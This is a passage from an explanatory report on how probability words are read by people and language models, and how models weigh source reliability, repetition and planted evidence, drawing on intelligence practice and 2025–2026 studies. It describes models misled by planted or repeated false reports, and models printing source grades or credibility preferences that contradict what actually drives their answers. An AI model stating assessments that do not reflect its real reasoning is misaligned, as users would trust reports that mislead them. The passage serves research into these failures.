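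Selection probably contributed to the Canadian results. The analysts usually had postgraduate degrees, and the senior ones, fewer than half of the team, wrote 68% of the forecasts. Review by managers may also have helped. Having to answer for mistakes could explain the analysts' caution, although the analysts Kelly and Mandel tested were underconfident on true-or-false questions even though the test was anonymous and little was at stake. Nobody has separated these causes in the Canadian office, so other agencies can't tell which of the office's practices to copy.

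### Forecasting against an opponent

These results are about forecasts, and grading a report is a different task. An analyst can check in June whether the factory has closed, but may not learn for years whether today's report of a stoppage is true if somebody is hiding the answer. The judgment that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories was about the present, so it would not have counted as a forecast in the Canadian study.

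The 2025 survey did ask about the present. It gave officials no reports or sources to assess, but one of its experiments may still be relevant. Half of the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the sum averaged 110%, so people tended to favour whichever statement they were asked about. A planted report also presents a single claim, so readers might resist it better if they estimated the chances of several explanations together.

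None of these studies identifies which forecasts relied on planted evidence, and the average score could easily be good even if some did. Suppose a deceiver had led analysts to assign a 90% probability to something false in 15 of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts. If the other forecasts still averaged a Brier score of 0.074, the overall score would have risen only to 0.081, even if those 15 forecasts mattered most.

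Feedback does little to protect against such an attack, because the deceiver can control what feedback the analyst gets. A German analyst who carefully scored Garbo's earlier reports would have become more confident in him just before he lied about Calais.

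## How are probability words misread by people and by language models?

The Canadian analysts' finished reports expressed probability only in words, so readers had to guess what a phrase such as "very unlikely" meant. People interpret such phrases very differently, sometimes even when they wrote them together.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds they had in mind. Kent personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, whose staff had assumed they were much lower.

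Kent then asked the other board members. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. They had reviewed the estimate together and agreed on the wording without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first tried to give numbers to 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They settled on five bands: "almost certain" (93% ± 6 points), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). They reserved "possible" for important events that an analyst could not put any odds on, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

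Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets", because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of likelihood. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss the precise meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words. Kent admitted this, and later experiments have largely supported it.

Kent had a related complaint about the Admiralty Code, which uses "possibly true" for a 3, in the middle of the number scale. In Kent's vocabulary, "possibly" gives no odds, which would make the label closer to a 6. Samet's captains also disagreed widely about what the label meant. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" but not on that of "possible".

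### The American and British scales

The US and UK now both have official scales for probability words. The American one is in ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which offers two sets of terms and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them. The British one, the Probability Yardstick, began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The government's current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

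| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
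| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

Neither scale seems to have changed since Britain published its guidance in March 2025. As of June 2026, the UK government page showed no later update. The American ranges date from January 2015, and later technical amendments dealt with training and the office that hears analysts' complaints. As of July 2026, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list, still gave the 2015 version.

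The scales differ most just below 50%. Suppose an analyst suspects that a short seller may control the regional news site, and puts the chance that the factory has stopped at 43%, as in one of the earlier calculations. The American term for that chance is "unlikely", while the British term is "realistic possibility", which sounds like a warning. The British term also modifies "possibility", which Kent had forbidden. The British ranges are set in steps of five points, and 50% is the only step without a term, so an analyst who considers the chances exactly even has to choose a term for higher or lower odds.

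Other organisations define the same words differently. NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%, which includes much of the US range for "very likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for 66% to 100% and "very likely" for 90% to 100%, so both terms apply to an event with a 95% chance.

### What readers think the words mean

A 2015 survey asked people to assign numbers to probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the median answers, and the table compares some of them with the official ranges.

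| Term | Median reader | US range | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 95–99% | About 95% to below 100% |
| Highly likely | 90% | Not used | About 80–90% |
| Likely | 70% | 55–80% | About 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20–45% | About 25–35% |
| Improbable | 10% | 20–45% | Not used |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | Not used | About 10–20% |

The positive terms fit the official ranges well, but readers interpret the negative ones as lower probabilities than either government intends. The American scale gives "likely" and "unlikely" symmetrical ranges around 50%, but the median readings add up to only 90% instead of 100%. It also treats "improbable" as a synonym for "unlikely", although readers gave "improbable" half the probability. Kent had noticed this problem. An analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important and calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than intended.

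People may interpret the words differently in a real sentence. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability that each one conveyed. Participants gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as a lower probability than it was meant to convey and "very unlikely" as a higher one. The pattern was much the same across countries and languages.

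This looks like the opposite of the survey result, in which "highly unlikely" meant only 5%. One possible reason is that readers of a sentence about the climate can mix the word's meaning with their own beliefs about the subject. Disagreement also moves averages towards the middle, because someone who misreads a word near 0% has much more room to guess too high than too low.

Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the probability words. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues compared several ways of providing the American ranges in an online experiment with 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth had no guide.

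Readers matched the official range 32% of the time without a guide and 66% of the time when the sentence gave the range in brackets. The table and the mouse-over note made no substantial difference. An AI assistant would therefore probably gain little by defining its terms on a help page. Readers who saw the range in brackets still missed it a third of the time, perhaps because some answered with their own beliefs about the event instead of what the sentence conveyed.

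### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The UK government prefers probability words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% might look more precise than it is. A former analyst objects to numbers more strongly in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points and that four broad categories would give more accurate results than the current seven. The analyst also recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework.

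One part of this objection is that small differences between an analyst's numbers contain no information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 forecasts from the tournament that Tetlock helped to run and rounded them to match common sets of probability words. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the seven American ranges, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so the finer distinctions did contain information.

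The loss from a single rounding is usually small. For a well-calibrated forecaster, reporting q instead of the true estimate p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. If an analyst thinks a closure is 56% likely and writes "likely", and a reader takes this as 67.5%, the middle of the American range, the rounding adds about 0.013, compared with the Canadian analysts' overall score of 0.074. However, the Brier score makes errors near zero look unimportant. Turning a 1% risk into a 5% risk adds only 0.0016, but a company insuring the factory would expect to pay five times as many claims.

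In 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser used survey experiments with national security professionals to examine another part of the objection, that numbers mislead the people who use them. Professionals given numerical probabilities became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, which is not what one would expect if numbers created a false sense of certainty. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

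In their 2021 review, *Words or Numbers?*, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel recommend expressing probabilities in numbers. They accept that numerical estimates are harder to get from analysts, and that readers who are bad with numbers may misunderstand them. But they argue that training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas the words are inherently vague. Their case is strong for analysts who regularly make forecasts and learn the results. For analysts with no forecasting record and little evidence, a range that reflects their uncertainty, such as 40–75%, would be better than either "likely" or "58%".

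### Probability and confidence

Readers still can't tell from a number how good the evidence behind it is. Intelligence agencies therefore report analytic confidence separately, usually as high, moderate or low. In the British system, the rating depends on the information available, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex or volatile the subject is. It also indicates how easily the judgement might change.

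ODNI bars U.S. intelligence analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that the factory has probably stopped" could mean that good evidence supports a probability of about 70%, or that the writer is almost sure it has stopped.

Probability and confidence are not fully independent. The US National Intelligence University made this point in a paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024. Its example is a forecast that one invented country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow, followed by a statement of low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. "Probably" with moderate confidence is plausible. A rating system that allowed every combination would let analysts make claims they couldn't defend.

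NIU found that American agencies had never agreed on what "confidence" means. A 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. All the agencies gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered how difficult the question was or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. "Moderate confidence" could therefore account for possible deception at one agency but not at another. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. One complained that the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

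Readers also confuse confidence with probability. In 2023, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel published two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence terms moved the centre of the range around an estimate more than they changed its width, although a statement of low confidence should widen the range without moving its centre. Both the analysts and the other participants treated confidence partly as another measure of probability.

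This makes some sense, because a reader who has other information should give less weight to a judgement with weak support, and may move back towards their own earlier view. But the analyst should already have allowed for the weak evidence when choosing "likely" over "almost certain", so a reader who lowers the probability again for the same reason counts the weakness twice.

The participants also struggled to use single words consistently. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-analysts gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks separated the questions about their best estimate and their upper and lower limits. Most non-analysts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split.

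Any two-part rating, including one from an AI assistant, carries the same risk. If an assistant answers "likely, low confidence", many users will probably read this as "slightly less likely". Putting the ratings in separate sentences may not help much, since NIU reports that confusion continued after the 2015 directive required it. Another option is to use different kinds of symbols. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material. According to a CIA account, the experiment covered two of the DIA's major product lines. The DIA eventually dropped the system, although some later reports still gave chances out of ten.

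It might be clearer to state how new evidence would change the estimate. Suppose the chance of a stoppage is 67%, and a customer could watch the factory gate for lorries. If the chance of seeing none is 80% when the factory has stopped and 20% when it is running, seeing none would raise the probability of a stoppage to 89%, and seeing one would lower it to 33%. Readers would be unlikely to mistake "About 67%, but an hour at the gate could change that to 89% or 33%" for a second probability rating. The statement also indicates a next step, as British confidence statements are supposed to do where they can. But somebody has to estimate how informative the new evidence would be.

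### How language models interpret the words

Mayank Kejriwal and two colleagues compared human readings of 17 probability phrases with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0 in a study published in *npj Complexity*. The models assigned numbers to the phrases in dozens of scenarios, some in Chinese. According to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, the models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the 17 phrases. Models and people agreed well on phrases such as "almost certain" and less well on those nearer the middle of the probability scale.

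Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a human reader assumes about 65%. On the British scale, 80% is "highly likely". The models' answers also became more rigid when the researchers replaced neutral wording with "he" or "she". For several phrases, GPT-3.5 was closer to human readings than GPT-4 was.

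Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on 11 probability expressions. They asked each model ten times to put a number from 0 to 100 on each expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

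The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the other expressions. The difference seemed larger for negative terms such as "unlikely", but only by about two percentage points on average, and Petridis and colleagues do not consider this established. The higher numbers made the models more symmetrical, with their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. This symmetry puts the models closer to the American official scale than human readers are, but it doesn't help a person interpret the models' answers.

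Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe that probability, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, and ten of the 19 models had average errors below eight. Four smaller models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) had average errors of 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 points a model would get by always answering 50.

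Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but not closer to human readings, and it sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it judged how often the question's text would appear in ordinary writing.

An assistant that searches the web has to interpret other people's hedges as well as write its own, so errors can build up. For example, a news site might write that a stoppage is "possible", meaning about 37%. A model that reads this as 51% could then tell the user that the chances are about even, which overstates the source's estimate without any new evidence.

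The model's own beliefs can also change how it reads a hedge. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues asked models to judge how certain another speaker was about a statement. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement themselves, and this bias was much larger than in people. A model that believed the factory had closed would therefore tend to exaggerate a source's confidence that it had. Quoting the source's exact words beside the model's estimate would at least let the user notice the exaggeration.

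Kejriwal suggests that AI systems should print a numerical range beside probability words or ask users what they mean by them. Evidence from Wintle and colleagues supports printing the range when the readers are people. But a range helps only if it reflects how often the model is right when it uses that word.

### Making the words match the evidence

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether a model's hedges reveal when it is wrong. They built a table of how people interpret 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions using such expressions, and used the table to convert the expressions to numbers. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics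 problems, where they did worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues then replaced the human readings with numbers fitted to each model's record. If a model used "possible" by itself in 100 answers and got 80 right, the best-fitting value for "possible" would be about 80%, whatever people normally mean by it. Rare expressions appear in too few answers for a reliable estimate, so the method pulls their values towards those of similar expressions. The fitted numbers predicted errors about as well as methods that generate many answers to each question, with much less computation. However, they only help software or a user who has the fitted table, and someone who sees only the word "possible" will still underestimate that model.

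In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) change the wording instead. In one version of their method, a model answers the same question 20 times, and software groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is a first estimate of confidence. The researchers correct this estimate using questions with known answers, then look up expressions that readers should interpret as roughly the corrected figure. Another model rewrites the answer using those expressions.

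The lookup table stores a range of likely readings for each expression, not just an average. Two expressions might both suggest 70% on average, even though readers disagree much more about one than the other. The method is designed to match both the average and the spread.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with three sets of questions. When they used agreement among the 20 answers as the measure of confidence, the calibration error of the final wording fell by 45% to 59%. The improvement was 30% to 62% when they made the correction on one set of questions and tested it on another. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge when it was uncertain.

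In the main tests, three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, rather than people, judged how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues compared these judges with human ratings, but models from the same three families were among the least consistent in Petridis and colleagues' test. The reported gains may therefore overstate how much a human reader would benefit.

The method also measures confidence from the model's own answers. If the assistant answered 20 times from the same planted story about the factory, all 20 answers might agree that production had stopped. The rewritten answer could then state that the factory had "almost certainly" closed, which would closely match the measured confidence.

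## Do language models weigh who said it as well as what was said?

An AI assistant that gets the same answer 20 times from one planted story will sound sure of it. One defence is to give less weight to sources with poor records. To do this, a model must recognise which source is more reliable and let that change its answer. Many recent models recognise the more reliable source almost perfectly when shown the sources' records, but they differ greatly in how much they let this change their answers.

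### Swapping two track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, the model must work out which of two cabinets holds a reference binder. Each scenario includes a trusted earlier record, in this case of where the binder was at 10:00. In the main test, two sources then give conflicting reports of where it was at 12:00. The model also sees that, in eight earlier cases, one source was right seven times and the other four, which is no better than guessing.

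The researchers asked which source had the better record and which location the evidence supported at 14:00. They asked each question in a separate conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the other. Then they swapped the two records, left everything else alone, and asked again. A model that always followed the source with the better record would change its choice of location with every swap, an effect of 100 percentage points, while a model that ignored the records would score 0.

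The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and the eight models that identified the better source at least 98% of the time. The last two columns come from related tests. One changed whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one, and the other changed whether the trusted record or the later reports came first on the page. The last column shows the size of the effect regardless of its direction.

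| Model | Recognised the better source | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
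| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol changed its choice in all 300 pairs and Qwen3.8-27B in none. In the pairs where a model identified the better source both times, the effect was still 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, so failure to recognise the better source doesn't explain the small effects.

A small effect can be reasonable. The reports in this test rested on evidence that showed only part of the binder's label, so a model could reasonably stay with the 10:00 location whichever source had the better record. Its confidence might also have dropped from 95% to 60% without changing its choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't mark any answer in this test as correct. Qwen3.5-27B's results are harder to justify, because its choices moved by 44 points when the researchers rearranged the text and by less than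 one point when they swapped the sources' records.

A large effect is not always good either. A model that always believed the source with the better track record would have believed the double agent Garbo, whose record MI5 had built to deceive the Germans.

The models were also worse at comparing track records than the table suggests. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol recognised the tie 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 32% and GPT-5.4 only 4%. GPT-5.4's rate rose to 83% when both had been right four times. A model that can't tell when two records are equal would be unreliable at judging letter grades, even if it always picks the better of two unequal records.

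### Independent evidence

In the factory story, the assistant has to notice that three links lead back to one newsroom. A test that varied this kind of overlap, along with the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, found that overlap had an effect of 70.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol. The small effect may not mean that GPT-6 Sol is bad at noticing overlap. Changing both sources' records from four out of eight to seven out of eight moved its choices by 94.3 points, which probably left little room for other factors to affect them.

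A simpler test used two messages and two messengers throughout, and varied only whether both messengers passed on the same observation or each passed on a separate one. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. For Claude Opus 4.7 the effect was 27.0 points, about half its result in the other test, so a single "independence score" for a model would be misleading.

The researchers also had one messenger repeat the same report, which adds no evidence either way. GPT-5.4 became 2.7 points more likely to accept the report, Claude Opus 4.7 became 17.3 points more likely, and GPT-6 Sol became 23.0 points less likely. Sending an honest report twice doesn't make it less likely to be true, so GPT-6 Sol's drop was unwarranted, even if it might look like healthy suspicion.

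### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence by inserting text just before the question, without adding new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another set out the same facts in a structured record. A third added a rule to that record: consider each source's history, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and don't count repeated reports from one origin as independent. As a control, a fourth version added irrelevant text of similar length to the structured record.

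| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

*Effect of swapping the two sources' records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.*

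Restating the facts made the two larger models respond to track records, and the rule made them respond much more. Laying the facts out neatly had little or no more effect than restating them in prose. A model given a table of source grades therefore might not use them, and a sentence explaining how the grades should affect the answer may help more.

Restating the facts also made all three models less sensitive to independent evidence, but adding the rule raised their sensitivity above its original level. The smallest model never responded to track records, but adding the rule to the structured record raised its response to independent evidence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Even adding irrelevant text cut the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so a test without that control would have overstated the effect of restating the facts.

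All three models come from one developer, and the best result, 65 points, is well below GPT-6 Sol's result without help. This experiment did not include the newer Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate test, adding the exact counts of each source's correct reports left that model's swap effect at zero.

### Reputations and stated percentages

An assistant searching the web rarely gets a list of a site's past reports, so it has to rely on what it learned about the site in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news outlet had given a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the correct answer. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured with a score that combines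 several published ratings.

An outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models changed their answers. The correlation was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. When the same figure came from two outlets, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one just 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and resisting false ones, but the source had no more influence on their answers. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

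These correlations probably understate how much the source matters when a model is uncertain. When a model can already answer correctly, it should ignore a wrong figure even from a reputable outlet, and including those cases lowers the average.

To find out which ability was failing, the researchers asked the models to rate each outlet before answering. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, and the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. So the models were only moderately good at judging outlets and at acting on those judgements. Rating the outlet first helped, but the changes in the models' answers still correlated at only 0.09 with the published scores.

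Another way to test the second ability is to tell the model how reliable the source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model deferred to the wrong answer in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases respectively, and a Claude model in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little, which fits its small response to swapped records. A source that is right 90% of the time is good evidence, so Gemma's 58.6% doesn't prove that it was gullible.

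Bayes' rule gives a clearer standard. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The likelihood ratio for the answer it names is

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25% the ratio is 1, so the source's opinion should change nothing. At r = 0 the ratio is 0, so the model should rule out the answer the source named. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B became more likely to choose the named answer in both cases. The same models became less likely to choose an answer when told outright that it was wrong, so they could use a plain denial but not a reliability figure that implied the same thing. Both models are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

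### When repetition beats authority

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied which kinds of sources language models prefer when facts conflict. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, with both versions equally plausible. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

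Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is consistent with the effect of popularity that Ashkinaze and colleagues found.

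Repetition could reverse these preferences. The researchers set one government table against social media sources in three ways:

| Evidence on the social media side | Average change in preference (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 | Government |

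How often the text appeared mattered much more than the number of accounts behind it. Evidence lineage requires nearly the opposite, because repeating a text never adds a witness, though a second account might. If models treated news stories the same way, the two sites that copied the factory story could outweigh an official statement that the factory was still running.

These were mostly small or medium-sized models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and they had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 reacted weakly to a repeated report, which suggests that some newer models are less vulnerable. But the two tests repeated information in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly.

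Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences. They then trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, which learned to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once.

Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%. Repeating an unattributed table had shifted the model's preference away from a government source by 45.9 points before the training, and shifted it by 9.6 points afterwards. When nothing was repeated, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training had used only newspapers and individuals, so its effect carried over to other kinds of sources.

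However, the repeated tables were word-for-word copies, which ordinary software could delete. A deceiver would reword each copy, and it is unclear whether the training would help then. A model that has learned to disregard repetitions of a claim might also disregard a second witness who confirms it.

### When a source's record changes

A score of seven correct reports out of eight doesn't show whether the mistake came first or last. The order can matter a lot, because a source that has just started making mistakes may have lost its access or changed sides.

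The US Army Research Laboratory tested this on BLOOM, an early language model released in 2022. In *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models*, Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues (2024) gave the model 30 days of forecasts by an invented weatherman, each marked correct or incorrect, then had it continue the text for day 31. In some versions, his accuracy changed halfway through. The researchers assumed a person would continue the pattern of the last 15 days, and scored the model from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

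In an earlier study by Zaroukian, BLOOM handled the simplest change in a weatherman's accuracy perfectly. When he had been right for 15 days and then wrong for 15, it predicted in all 20 runs that he would be wrong. It did worse on less regular patterns, and its average score was 0.36, where lower is better. Small changes in wording made a large difference. Asking what the weatherman "likely said" improved the score to 0.28, but asking what he "most likely said" worsened it to 0.75, because the model then always predicted that he would be right, even after 15 days of mistakes. Adding a second weatherman who was always wrong worsened the first one's score to 0.59.

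The improvement to 0.28 may be chance, because the score moved from 0.36 to 0.44 when the researchers repeated the original test with the same wording. They also point out that a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the first 15 days, so the test doesn't show that BLOOM detected any change. Nobody checked what people would predict.

Later models have probably improved. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed that models can adjust their trust in other models based on their past interactions. A harder test for deception would include a source that is accurate on trivial matters and lies only when the answer is important. Neither the weatherman's forecasts nor the eight earlier cases in the binder scenarios varied in importance.

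### Testing a printed grade

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to label each document's source quality before answering. But a model can print a correct label that has no effect on its answer, even though a user who sees the label will naturally assume that it does.

The label may even contradict the model's behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the one shown by the choices. Gemma-3-27B, for example, rated older people as more credible but favoured facts from younger ones.

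Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap using documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, fan fiction and unattributed rants. The models could identify the more trustworthy sources. But when an untrustworthy document was the only one that answered a question, most models repeated its claim nearly every time, despite instructions to answer only from trustworthy sources. The gap was smaller in models that reason step by step before answering.

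Models can also fail to act on a flaw in the claim itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a lone dissenter claimed a margin of error about 50 times too small for the sample size. All six models nearly always spotted the error when reviewing the claim by itself. In the chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin in its written reasoning only 29% of the time, and in about half of those cases it endorsed the source anyway.

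A checklist of specific errors made two models more selective in Pradhan and Goley's tests, although they conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. They measured a dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it followed the dissenter). The checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid statistics only from 0.58 to 0.54. However, the checklist named the errors in advance, which a real user could rarely do.

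A grade that matches the answer doesn't show that the grade influenced it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about retrieved pages. A model that answers "Paris" after reading a page that gives that answer might have answered "Paris" without it. Replacing the page with one that gives "Rome" shows whether the model follows the page.

A developer could test a source grade in the same way. In the factory example, the regional news site's report raised the chance of a stoppage from 20% to 67%. If the site's record instead showed that it reported stoppages equally often whether or not they happened, the chance should stay at 20%. The developer could give the assistant the same story with each record in turn. If the assistant lowers the site's grade but still answers 67%, the grade has no effect on the answer.

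The test also needs cases in which the answer should stay the same. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a model switches its answer when it should and how often it switches when it shouldn't. In the factory example, the developer could reorder the pages or print the same story twice. If the assistant then changes its answer, it is reacting to something other than evidence.

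Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, the effect of swapping two sources' records rose from 6.3 to 100 points, while the effect of independent evidence in the main test fell from 70.2 to 0.7.

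## Does a model's confidence stay calibrated when its data are poisoned?

A source grade may have no effect on a model's answer, so users need another sign of when to doubt the answer, and the obvious choice is the model's own confidence. This can work well on ordinary questions, because the best models' confidence is now about as accurate as a person's. But when researchers put false material in what a model reads, its accuracy can collapse while its confidence falls much less. Researchers know far less about the effect of poisoned training data, because they have rarely measured confidence after such an attack.

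### Confidence on ordinary questions

There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The simplest is to ask the model for one. The second is to look at the probabilities it assigns to candidate tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes. High probabilities for the tokens in an answer suggest that the model is sure of it, but many companies don't give outsiders access to these probabilities. The third is to measure agreement among repeated answers, as Yeh and colleagues did.

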